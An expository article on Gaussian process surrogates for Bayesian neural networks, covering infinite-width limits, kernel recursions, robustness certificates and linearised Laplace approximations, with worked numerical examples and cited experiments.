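# Gaussian process surrogates for Bayesian neural networks and the missing error bounds on the network

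## What is a Bayesian neural network, and why replace it with a Gaussian process?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of an image, passes it through layers of simple units and returns an output $f_w(x)$, where $w$ stands for all the weights. Ordinary training searches for one good value of $w$. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over $w$, so its output at any input is also a distribution. When plausible weight settings give very different outputs for the same input, that distribution is wide, and a user can take this as a warning that the prediction is uncertain.

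A Gaussian process is a statistical model that, like a BNN, gives a distribution over functions, and its predictions can be calculated with a few lines of matrix algebra. Researchers who want to prove something about a BNN have therefore proved it about a Gaussian process that resembles the network. This Gaussian process is a surrogate, a tractable model that they analyse in place of the network.

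### From prior to prediction

A BNN starts from a prior $p(w)$, the distribution of the weights before any data. The default is a Gaussian centred on zero, mostly for convenience. As Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out, no theory shows it to be better than the alternatives. Training data $D$ then enter through the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$, the probability of the observed outputs if the weights were $w$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

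$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

To predict the output $y$ at a new input $x^*$, the BNN averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y \mid x^*, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

Nobody can compute either integral for a network of useful size. The likelihood depends on the network's output, so the integrand is a complicated nonlinear function of $w$ with no closed-form integral. Summing over a grid is also infeasible, because a grid with ten values per weight has $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ points for a network with a million weights.

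Training therefore returns an approximate posterior $q(w)$, a simpler distribution used in place of $p(w \mid D)$. Variational inference searches a convenient family of distributions, often independent Gaussians, for the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) from the exact posterior. The Laplace method finds a peak of the posterior and centers a Gaussian there with matching curvature. Dropout, which switches units off at random, also gives a distribution over networks.

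Variational inference minimises the divergence of $q$ from the exact posterior, which equals $\log p(D)$ minus a quantity that the computer can estimate. Since $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $q$, the search can maximise that quantity without knowing $\log p(D)$. But calculating the divergence itself requires $p(D)$, the intractable integral from above, so the search returns the best $q$ it found without measuring how far that $q$ is from the exact posterior.

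Even with a simple $q$, the predictive integral usually has no closed form, because it still contains the network. People therefore sample weights from $q$ and average the resulting predictions. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), for instance, gives each weight of the linear and convolutional layers its own Gaussian and averages over 100 draws.

### Gaussian weights do not give Gaussian outputs

Gaussian weights do not generally make the network's output Gaussian, as the smallest possible example shows. A mean and a variance therefore don't describe the output completely, so we can't use them to skip the integral.

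A network with one input, one linear hidden unit, one output and no bias terms computes $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. Suppose both weights follow the standard Gaussian and $x = 1$. For any fixed $w_1$, the output is Gaussian with standard deviation $|w_1|$. But $w_1$ varies from draw to draw, so the output distribution is a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians. It has more mass near zero and in the tails than a single Gaussian with the same variance.

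The exact density of this output $h$ follows from a general formula that Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks*, derived for finite networks at a single input:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{\pi} K_0(|h|),$$

where $K_0$ is a modified Bessel function. The density goes to infinity at $h = 0$, and its tails fall off roughly like $e^{-|h|}$, far more slowly than the $e^{-h^2/2}$ of a Gaussian. Its variance is 1, the same as the standard Gaussian's. Its average fourth power is 9, where the Gaussian has 3, and about 2% of the probability lies beyond three standard deviations, against 0.27% for the Gaussian. Anyone who replaced this output with a Gaussian of the right mean and variance would underestimate large deviations by a factor of seven.

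The mismatch is more obvious when a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero, replaces the linear unit. The output is then exactly zero in the half of all draws where $w_1$ is negative, and no Gaussian with positive variance puts that much probability on a single point.

The error of a Gaussian approximation depends on how much the weights vary. Suppose training has left both weights near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so $w_1 = 1 + 0.1\,a$ and $w_2 = 1 + 0.1\,b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent standard Gaussians. The product is $1 + 0.1(a + b) + 0.01\,ab$. The first two terms are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.14, and the non-Gaussian remainder has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Greater width also helps, because the output of a layer with many hidden units is a sum of many small products, and under suitable conditions it becomes Gaussian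 in the infinite-width limit. A Gaussian surrogate can rely on small weight variation or large width, but both leave an error in any network we can actually run.

### What a Gaussian process is

A Gaussian process (GP) is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It is determined by a mean function, which gives the average value at each input, and a kernel $k(x, x')$, which gives the covariance of the values at $x$ and $x'$. A common kernel is $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, which makes the function's values nearly equal at nearby inputs and nearly uncorrelated at distant ones.

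Now condition the GP on $n$ training inputs with observed targets $t$, each equal to the function's value plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Write $K$ for the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $k_*$ for the vector of kernel values between the test input $x^*$ and the training inputs. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior at $x^*$ is Gaussian, and Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, state its mean and variance as

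$$\bar\mu(x^*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} t,$$

$$\bar\Sigma(x^*) = k(x^*, x^*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

A single training point shows how they work. Suppose it is at $x = 0$, with target 1 and noise variance 0.1, and we predict at $x^* = 1$ with the kernel above. The covariance between the two inputs is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$, so the posterior mean is $0.61/1.1 \approx 0.55$ and the variance is $1 - 0.37/1.1 \approx 0.67$. At $x^* = 5$, the covariance is nearly zero and the prediction returns to the prior, with mean near 0 and variance near 1. The targets affect only the mean, while the variance depends on where the data are.

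The same algebra gives the joint distribution of the function's values at two test inputs, and therefore the distribution of the difference between those values, which is also Gaussian. This is a large part of the GP's appeal as a surrogate, because questions about perturbed inputs concern such differences.

However, the formulas require inverting an $n \times n$ matrix, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets. They are exact for Gaussian observation noise, an assumption that suits regression but not class labels, so Lee and colleagues handled image classification by treating the labels as numbers to regress on.

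### Perturbations, certificates and distances

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the model's answer wrong. For example, altering a few pixels can make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. To rule out such changes, one first has to define the input region $T$, the set of perturbed inputs to consider around a test point $x^*$. $T$ could be all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1% of its range.

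A certificate is a proved bound on the behaviour of a specified model for every input in $T$. An example is a proof that no image in $T$ lowers a given model's score for "stop sign" by more than 0.1. Testing a million images from $T$ without finding a failure provides evidence but not a certificate, because $T$ contains infinitely many images.

For a random function the bound has to be on a probability. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, use the probability that somewhere in $T$ the function $z$ falls by more than $\delta$ below its value at the test point:

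$$\phi = P\big(\exists\, x' \in T:\; z(x^*) - z(x') > \delta \;\big|\; D\big).$$

The prediction counts as safe with probability $1 - \epsilon$ if $\phi \le \epsilon$. The quantifier inside the probability matters because it covers all of $T$ at once. In the paper's illustration, $T$ has ten points, and at each of them, independently, the function stays below a threshold with probability 0.85. The probability that it does so at all ten is $0.85^{10}$, or about 0.2. Checking the predictive distribution one input at a time would miss this. For a GP, theorems give upper bounds on $\phi$ over a continuous region. Such a bound can be loose, so a failure to certify does not prove that an adversarial perturbation exists.

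The last tool is a way to measure how far apart two distributions are. Think of each as a heap of sand with total mass 1. The Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of moving one heap onto the other:

$$W_\rho(p, q) = \Big( \inf_{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\gamma}\, \|u - v\|^\rho \Big)^{1/\rho},$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all joint distributions of $u$ and $v$ in which $u$ follows $p$ and $v$ follows $q$. $W_1$ is the mean distance moved and $W_2$ the root mean square. If $q$ is $p$ shifted by 3 units, both distances are 3. They part ways over rare, large differences: if 99% of the mass is already in place and the remaining 1% has to travel 10 units, $W_1$ is 0.1 and $W_2$ is 1. For two Gaussians on the line, with means $m_1, m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1, s_2$, the formula reduces to $W_2^2 = (m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2$. A small $W_2$ also forces the means and variances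 to be close, which is one reason that Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, chose it to compare networks with Gaussian models.

### Which network?

People say "the network" for at least three different objects, and a theorem about one of them need not hold for the others.

Bayes' rule defines the exact posterior at finite width. This posterior is the cleanest target for theory, but nobody has computed it for a large network. The two-weight network shows why it is hard to describe simply. Suppose the only observation is an output of about 1 at $x = 1$. The weight pairs $(1, 1)$, $(2, \tfrac12)$ and $(-1, -1)$ all fit it equally well, so the posterior has two curved ridges, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

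Training returns the approximate posterior $q$. For those two ridges, independent Gaussians on the two weights would typically cover only one ridge, approximating its bend with an axis-aligned ellipse. Sampling methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo are not restricted to such a shape. They produce a sequence of weight settings whose distribution converges to the exact posterior if the chain runs long enough. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling now requires about as much computation as the initial optimisation, though they say typical uses involve millions of parameters. They cite a small image-classification network for which sampling was slightly more accurate than an ensemble of ordinary networks (0.91 against 0.90). Better predictions are a good reason to sample, but they do not measure how far a finite chain is from the exact posterior. Sommer and Rügamer expect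 the starting point and the limited number of samples to be the main sources of error.

In deployment, a user sees the average over a finite number of samples. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, distinguish this average from the mean prediction under $q$ and note that a fixed number of draws does not guarantee that the two agree. They tested an 18-layer image classifier with a Laplace posterior on 1,000 images from 100 classes. With 30 draws per image, the top class matched that of a 1,000-draw reference for 98.4% of the images, and reaching 99.8% took 136 draws. They propose drawing until a confidence bound separates the leading class from the rest, which took 48.6 draws on average and left about a tenth of the images unresolved at the cap of 200. This guarantee relates the finite average to $q$ at one input at a time, and does not cover the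 exact posterior or the other inputs in $T$.

A BNN with a fixed distribution over its weights can be robust in two senses. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes probabilistic robustness from decision robustness. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a single network drawn from the posterior keeps its outputs within a safe set for every input in $T$. Decision robustness means that the BNN's optimal decision, taken over the whole distribution, stays in the safe set for every input in $T$. The two can differ because individual draws can fail at different inputs while their average stays safe at all of them.

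A GP certificate therefore leaves a gap, whose size depends on which of these objects one cares about. Cardelli and colleagues applied their GP bounds to fully connected ReLU networks on images of handwritten digits. They relied on weak convergence, meaning that the network's output distribution approaches that of a GP as the hidden layers widen. This limit does not bound the error for a network with 500 units per layer, or even 5,000. The GP also matches networks with exact Bayesian inference, whereas the deployed system averages draws from some approximate posterior $q$.

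Applying a bound proved for the surrogate to the particular network in use therefore also requires a bound on the distance between them. For a certificate over $T$, this second bound must hold across all of $T$. According to Adams and colleagues, earlier GP approximations either covered only untrained networks with independent, identically distributed weights or had no guarantee of correctness.

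## How does a very wide network become a Gaussian process?

Before a BNN is fitted to data, its weights follow the prior, and drawing every weight from that prior gives a random function. In a wide network, each value of this function is a sum of many small random contributions, and such sums tend to be Gaussian. In the 1990s Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, used this fact to show that the prior of an infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process. Cardelli and colleagues relied on the extension of his result to deep networks when they applied their GP bounds to ReLU networks.

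### One hidden layer

Take a network with $N$ hidden units and one output:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\, h_j(x), \qquad h_j(x) = \phi(a_j + u_j \cdot x).$$

Here $\phi$ is the nonlinearity (e.g. ReLU), $u_j$ and $a_j$ are the input weights and bias of hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ is its output weight. Under the prior, all these weights and biases are independent zero-mean Gaussians, with the same variances for every unit. The $N$ terms $v_j h_j(x)$ are therefore independent and identically distributed.

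The prior gives $v_j$ the variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, because with a fixed variance the variance of the sum would grow with the number of units. Each term then has variance $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[h_j(x)^2]/N$, and the sum of the $N$ terms has variance $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[h_j(x)^2]$ at every width. By the central limit theorem, the sum approaches a Gaussian as $N$ grows, provided each term has finite variance. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, notes that Gaussian weights with a bounded nonlinearity such as tanh guarantee finite variance, and that the other common nonlinearities also satisfy this condition.

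At $x = 1$, the output of the two-weight network $w_2 w_1 x$ had an average fourth power of 9, where a Gaussian with the same variance has 3. With $N$ such linear units side by side and the output weights scaled as above, the average fourth power falls to $3 + 6/N$, which is 3.6 with ten units and 3.06 with a hundred. The single ReLU unit was even less Gaussian, since its output was exactly zero in half of all draws. With ten ReLU units, the output is exactly zero only when all ten are off, which happens in one draw out of 1,024.

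A Gaussian output at one input is not yet a Gaussian process, which needs jointly Gaussian values at any finite set of inputs. The same argument covers this. List the network's values at $k$ inputs as a vector. Each hidden unit contributes one random vector to the sum, the contributions of different units are independent, and the multivariate central limit theorem applies. The mean is zero and the kernel is

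$$K(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[h_j(x)\,h_j(x')\big],$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the output bias. No individual weight appears in it. The nonlinearity and a few variances determine the whole process.

The hidden units also determine how the function responds to small changes in the input. According to Neal, smooth hidden units give a correlation between nearby inputs of roughly $1 - |x-x'|^2$, while step-shaped units give roughly $1 - |x-x'|$, as in Brownian motion. Ignoring constants, a perturbation of size 0.01 then changes the output by about 0.014 standard deviations with smooth units and 0.14 with step-shaped units. Certifying the GP would therefore give very different results for two networks that differ only in the shape of their units.

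If a network has several outputs, they become independent in the infinite-width limit, even though they share all their hidden units. The weights into different outputs are independent with mean zero, so the outputs are uncorrelated, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are independent. For example, a classifier's scores for "cat" and "dog" are independent random functions before any data are observed.

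Neal's argument left the expectation in the kernel to be worked out for each nonlinearity. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams worked it out for sigmoidal and Gaussian hidden units. He noted that, paradoxically, an infinite network may be easier to compute with than a finite one.

### Adding layers

For a deep network, write $z^l_i(x)$ for the value that unit $i$ of one layer receives from the layer below, before the nonlinearity:

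$$z^l_i(x) = b^l_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N_l} W^l_{ij}\,\phi\big(z^{l-1}_j(x)\big).$$

This is again a sum of many random terms. If the $z^{l-1}_j$ are independent draws from a GP with kernel $K^{l-1}$, the terms are independent and the central limit theorem applies a second time. Lee and colleagues used this to compute the kernel of a deep network one layer at a time:

$$K^l(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\big],$$

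where $z$ and $z'$ are jointly Gaussian with variances $K^{l-1}(x,x)$ and $K^{l-1}(x',x')$ and covariance $K^{l-1}(x,x')$. The recursion starts from $K^0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, x\cdot x'/d$ for inputs with $d$ components. However deep the network, each step needs only three numbers from the step before.

The condition that the $z^{l-1}_j$ form a GP holds only once the layer below is already infinite. Lee and colleagues therefore sent the widths to infinity in turn, the first layer before the second and so on, although networks are not widened this way in practice. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved the result for layers that all grow together, even at very different rates. At finite width the terms in the sum are not independent, because they all depend on the same random units further down. They are still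 exchangeable, meaning that relabelling the units does not change their joint distribution, so the proof uses a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables.

An appendix by Lee and colleagues has a second derivation that gives a better picture of what width does. Freeze everything below a given layer. The weights into that layer are Gaussian, so its values at any set of inputs are *exactly* Gaussian, at any width, and their covariance depends on the matrix of averages

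$$\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{j=1}^{N_l}\phi\big(z^{l-1}_j(x)\big)\,\phi\big(z^{l-1}_j(x')\big).$$

When the lower layers are no longer held fixed, the covariance matrix becomes random, and the output is a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances. In the two-weight network at $x = 1$, the matrix was the single number $w_1^2$, which varied widely from draw to draw. With many units, it is an average of many terms, and its variance shrinks like $1/N_l$. In the infinite-width limit, the covariance is the same for every draw, so the mixture becomes a single Gaussian.

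### The ReLU kernel by hand

For ReLU units the expectation has a closed form, which Lee and colleagues take from earlier work on kernels. Let $q$ and $q'$ be the variances of $z$ and $z'$, let $\rho$ be their correlation, and turn the correlation into an angle $\theta = \arccos\rho$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\big] = \frac{\sqrt{q\,q'}}{2\pi}\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

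Multiplying this by $\sigma_w^2$ and adding $\sigma_b^2$ gives the kernel of the next layer. Setting $x' = x$ gives $\theta = 0$ and $K^l(x,x) = \sigma_b^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_w^2 K^{l-1}(x,x)$. ReLU halves the signal's mean square, so a weight variance of 2 with no bias keeps the output variance constant from layer to layer. Small departures from 2 compound, so after twenty layers without bias, a weight variance of 2.2 multiplies the output variance by about 6.7, and a weight variance of 1.8 divides it by about 8.

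With $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0$, the starting kernel gives the inputs $x = (1,0)$ and $x' = (0,1)$ variance 1 each and covariance 0. Their correlation is therefore 0, which means $\theta = \pi/2$. After one hidden layer, the correlation is $1/\pi \approx 0.318$.

Two independent values come out correlated because ReLU outputs are never negative. The ReLU of a standard Gaussian has mean 0.399, so the product of two independent ones has mean 0.159, and the weight variance doubles that to 0.318.

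For the second hidden layer, $\cos\theta = 0.318$ gives $\theta = 1.247$ and $\sin\theta = 0.948$, so the correlation is

$$\frac{0.948 + (3.142 - 1.247)\times 0.318}{\pi} \approx 0.494.$$

A third layer raises it to about 0.60, and after ten it is about 0.87.

Suppose we observe, without noise, that the function equals 1 at $x$. The GP conditioning formulas then give the exact Bayesian prediction at $x'$ for an infinitely wide network, without training or sampling. With one hidden layer, the mean is 0.318 and the variance is $1 - 0.318^2 \approx 0.899$. With two hidden layers, the mean is 0.494 and the variance is about 0.756.

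Depth also reduces how much the function is likely to differ between the two inputs. Before any observation, the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ has variance 1.36 with one hidden layer, 1.01 with two and about 0.26 with ten. Lee and colleagues found that this decline continues indefinitely as layers are added. For ReLU networks the kernel moves every pair of inputs towards correlation 1, and the remaining differences between pairs eventually fall below the computer's rounding error, at which point accuracy decays towards chance. A GP matched to a very deep network can therefore look reassuringly steady only because its kernel no longer distinguishes between inputs.

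### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves open

The main theorem of Matthews and colleagues assumes that the weights and biases are independent Gaussians with mean zero, and that the weight variances are inversely proportional to the width. The nonlinearity must be continuous and grow at most linearly, $|\phi(u)| \le c + m|u|$, which allows ReLU and the sigmoid but not the exponential. If the number of layers is fixed and the width of every hidden layer goes to infinity, then for any countable list of inputs, the network's output converges in distribution to the GP with mean zero and the recursive kernel.

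The weights do not have to be Gaussian. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2023) proves that fully connected networks with quite general nonlinearities converge to a Gaussian process under conditions only on the moments of the weights.

This is weak convergence, so for any error tolerance some finite width is enough, but the theorem does not give the width required. Convergence rates, which relate the error to the width, need separate proofs.

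There is a further gap for certificates, because the probability $\phi$ that Cardelli and colleagues bound concerns the worst point in a continuous region $T$, which contains uncountably many inputs. Matthews and colleagues state that their result does not cover properties that depend on uncountably many inputs, such as continuity and boundedness. Their theorem applies when $T$ is a finite grid of test images, but it does not establish that the network's probability of failing somewhere in a continuous $T$ approaches the GP's, even in the limit of infinite width. A theorem about the convergence of whole continuous functions on $T$ would close this gap, but it would still not give the error at any given width.

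Finally, all of this is about the prior. Whether the posterior converges as well is a separate question with its own theorems.

### How well finite networks matched in experiments

Without a bound, we can still measure how much finite networks differ from the GP. Matthews and colleagues drew 2,000 random ReLU networks, evaluated each at ten random inputs, and compared the results with 2,000 draws from the matching GP. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between two sets of samples in the average value of any test function from a fixed class of smooth functions. The discrepancy fell as the networks widened. At equal width it was larger for deeper networks, as one would expect if each layer adds some non-Gaussianity.

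They then compared the networks' predictions with the GP's after conditioning both on data, using long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs so that poor sampling would not distort the comparison. The networks had three hidden layers of just 50 units each. The predictions agreed closely on five of six small datasets. On one dataset with 100 training points, the sampler needed 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the GP took a few seconds.

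On the sixth dataset, the two models made clearly different predictions, and the finite network's were better on average. The task was to predict the drag on a yacht hull from six attributes, again with 100 training points. Six is still a small number of input dimensions, but it was the most of any dataset. The five datasets on which the models agreed had between one and four. Those results show that 50 units can be enough for the models to agree on a simple problem, but an image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and Matthews and colleagues themselves warn against extrapolating that far.

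Lee and colleagues did work with images, but to reduce the computation they used ordinary fully connected networks trained by gradient descent rather than sampled from a posterior. They compared the best trained network with the best GP on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), using training sets from 100 images up to nearly the full data. On CIFAR-10 the GP was more accurate in all 18 comparisons. With 45,000 training images and ReLU units, it reached 55.7% accuracy against the network's 53.1%. The results on MNIST were much closer, and the network was more accurate in 5 of 18 comparisons. With 50,000 digits and ReLU units, the GP scored 98.75% and the network 98.64%. Wider networks tended to score closer to the GP.

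This result was surprising in 2017 because many people credited the success of neural networks to learned features, and this GP learns none. Two models with the same accuracy can still make different mistakes and have different distributions over functions, so the result is not evidence about certificates. The 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also weak even for 2017, because fully connected networks are poorly suited to photographs.

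Three years later, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale and included convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. They tried two ways of finishing such a network, either flattening the last layer into a vector or averaging it over all image positions (pooling). These are their CIFAR-10 accuracies with small learning rates and no other tricks:

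| Architecture | Single trained network | Ensemble of 64 networks | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46–48% | 58% | 58.6% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 57–61% | 67–71% | 66.7% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80–81% | 84–85% | 78.0% |

The ensemble column is the fairer comparison because a single trained network still carries some randomness from its starting weights, which the GP's mean prediction averages out. Averaging fully connected networks closes nearly the whole gap, so most of the GP's advantage over a single network came from lower variance. For pooled convolutional networks, which are much closer to what people used in practice, the GP did worse than even a single network. Better image preprocessing raised the GP's score to about 83%, still below the ensemble's.

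Lee and colleagues also found that a large learning rate or weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, can break the match between a network and its GP, even when the network is wide. Combined with early stopping, weight decay raised the accuracy of one version of the flattened convolutional network from about 61% to 76%, far above that of its GP. These settings are common, and extra width does not bring a network trained with them back to its infinite-width limit. The GP also required a lot of computation, with the kernel for the pooled architecture taking around 1,200 GPU hours on all of CIFAR-10.

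### When the limit is not Gaussian

In the cases so far, the infinite-width limit has been a GP, whatever the error at finite width. With a different prior, the limit may not be a GP.

The central limit theorem requires finite variance, which Cauchy variables don't have. The average of $N$ independent standard Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them. Suppose each hidden unit outputs only $+1$ or $-1$, and the output weights are independent Cauchy variables with width $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of hidden units. The network's output at any input is then a standard Cauchy variable for any $N$. About 20% of its probability lies beyond $\pm 3$, where a standard Gaussian has almost none.

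This happens because single units continue to matter. Under a Gaussian prior with a million units and $\sigma_w = 1$, a typical output weight is 0.001 and no unit has a visible effect. Under the Cauchy prior, about 47% of networks at any large width have at least one output weight with absolute value above 1. Neal regards this as a possible advantage because such units can represent hidden features of the data, which the Gaussian limit rules out.

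This limit is harder to work with than a GP. In 2022 Neal still wrote that there was no feasible way to do inference with it directly. Loría and Bhadra (2023), in *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks*, then found a way for a single hidden layer of $\pm 1$ units. They wrote the limit as a Gaussian whose covariance matrix is itself random, sampled that matrix, and applied the usual GP formulas to each sample. The limit is again a mixture of Gaussians, but the covariance stays random even at infinite width. They proved this for every prior in this family (the stable distributions, which include the Cauchy) except the Gaussian. In their experiments with one and two input dimensions, the method predicted functions with jumps better than GPs or finite networks did. But the computation it needs grows roughly as the number of data points raised to the power of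 the input dimension, so it is infeasible for images.

Dependence between weights can have a similar effect while every variance stays finite. Ayed, Jung and colleagues (2022) studied networks in which each hidden unit has its own random variance, shared by all the weights leaving that unit. In an extreme case, that variance is 1 with probability $1/N$ and 0 otherwise. Each weight then has variance $1/N$, just as under the Gaussian prior with $\sigma_w = 1$, but the number of units that affect the output follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 when $N$ is large. In 37% of networks there are no such units, so without a bias the output is zero everywhere. Two outputs of the same network are therefore both zero in 37% of draws, whereas independent outputs would both be zero in only 14%.

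In general, the limit of a wide network with dependent weights is a mixture of GPs with dependent outputs. Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025) argue in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* that this model is more realistic, since the weights of trained deep networks are dependent and heavy-tailed.

A milder version of this is common. People rarely know the right weight variance in advance, so they put a prior on it too, as Neal does in his models. The wide network is a GP for each fixed value of the variance, but a mixture of GPs when averaged over the possible values. A surrogate that fixes one value leaves out the uncertainty about the variance.

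The architecture can also prevent a Gaussian limit. Some networks, including certain autoencoders (which compress their input and then reconstruct it), need a narrow middle layer, or bottleneck. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) proves that when the other layers widen and the bottleneck does not, the limit is one GP feeding into another. Because the second GP's input is random, its output is generally not Gaussian, for much the same reason that the product of two Gaussian weights was not.

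## How is a Gaussian process built from a network that has already been trained?

The infinite-width kernel depends only on the architecture and the prior. Training moves each weight to its own value and makes the weights depend on one another, so the kernel no longer describes the network. To get a Gaussian process that resembles a particular trained network, researchers start from the trained weights. They can replace the network with a function that is linear in its weights, which has exactly Gaussian outputs at any width if the weights are Gaussian. They can also run the network many times and fit a Gaussian process to the outputs.

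### The linearised network

Let $w^*$ be the trained weights, and suppose that training has also returned a Gaussian $q(w)$ with mean $w^*$ and covariance matrix $S$. A first-order Taylor expansion around $w^*$ gives the linearised network:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, w) = f(x, w^*) + J(x)\,(w - w^*).$$

Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the row of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, evaluated at $w^*$. A network with several outputs has one row per output.

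At a fixed input, $f_{\text{lin}}$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian. Its values at several inputs are different weighted sums of the same variables, which makes them jointly Gaussian. The linearised network is therefore a GP. Since $w - w^*$ has mean zero, the mean and kernel are

$$m(x) = f(x, w^*), \qquad k(x, x') = \mathbb{E}\big[J(x)(w-w^*)(w-w^*)^\top J(x')^\top\big] = J(x)\,S\,J(x')^\top.$$

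The two-weight network $w_2 w_1 x$ has Jacobian $(x, x)$ when both weights are 1. If each weight varies independently around 1 with standard deviation 0.1, the kernel is $0.02\,x x'$. At $x = 1$, the exact output is $1 + 0.1(a+b) + 0.01\,ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent standard Gaussians. Linearising keeps the Gaussian part, $1 + 0.1(a+b)$, and drops $0.01\,ab$.

The expansion is linear only in the weights. $f_{\text{lin}}$ can be as nonlinear in $x$ as the network, because both $f(x, w^*)$ and $J(x)$ come from the network. The change in output between two inputs $x$ and $x'$, which matters for certificates, is Gaussian with mean $f(x,w^*) - f(x',w^*)$ and variance $(J(x)-J(x'))\,S\,(J(x)-J(x'))^\top$.

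### Where the Gaussian over the weights comes from

The Laplace method takes $S$ from the curvature of the training loss. Consider regression with targets $t_i$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\delta$ on each weight. At the peak of the posterior, the gradient of the negative log posterior is zero, so near $w^*$ it is roughly a constant plus $\tfrac12 (w-w^*)^\top H (w-w^*)$, where $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives. A density whose negative logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian, here with mean $w^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. Differentiating twice gives

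$$H = \delta I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i J(x_i)^\top J(x_i) - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(t_i - f(x_i,w^*)\big)\,\nabla^2_w f(x_i, w^*).$$

The last sum takes too much computation for a large network, and it can make $H^{-1}$ invalid as a covariance matrix. Most practical versions drop it and invert what remains, which is called the generalised Gauss–Newton (GGN) approximation. According to *laplax* (2025), a software library for Laplace approximations, the resulting covariance is valid at any weight setting if the regulariser is strictly convex. This is useful because optimisers rarely stop exactly at a peak.

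The Gaussian describes the posterior around only one trained solution, as *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) points out. The result also depends on which weights represent the trained function. In the two-weight network, the pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(2, \tfrac12)$ give the same function, but with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each weight, the linearised standard deviation of the output at $x=1$ is 0.14 for the first pair and 0.21 for the second. This lack of invariance can make the Laplace method unstable in practice, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026).

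The size of $S$ is also a problem. It has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights gives it $10^{12}$ entries. Programs therefore keep only the diagonal, one compressed block per layer, or the entries for the last layer's weights. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the last-layer variants as the most practical. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) studies linearised Laplace approximations that keep a chosen subset of the weights.

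Gaussian variational inference returns a mean and a covariance directly. The kernel formula stays the same, with the variational mean as the point of expansion and the variational covariance as $S$.

### Which model is equivalent to the GP?

Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, proved that the Laplace–GGN Gaussian is the exact posterior of a linear model. For regression, that model is

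$$\tilde t = J(x)\,w + \text{noise}, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \delta^{-1} I),$$

with noise variance $\sigma^2$. It has the same training inputs as the network but different targets:

$$\tilde t_i = t_i - f(x_i, w^*) + J(x_i)\,w^*.$$

A linear model with Gaussian weights is a GP, here with prior mean zero and prior kernel $\delta^{-1} J(x) J(x')^\top$. For $\delta = 1$ this is the neural tangent kernel, which theorists use to describe how very wide networks change during gradient descent. The theorem holds at any width and for classification losses such as cross-entropy, where the noise variance differs between data points.

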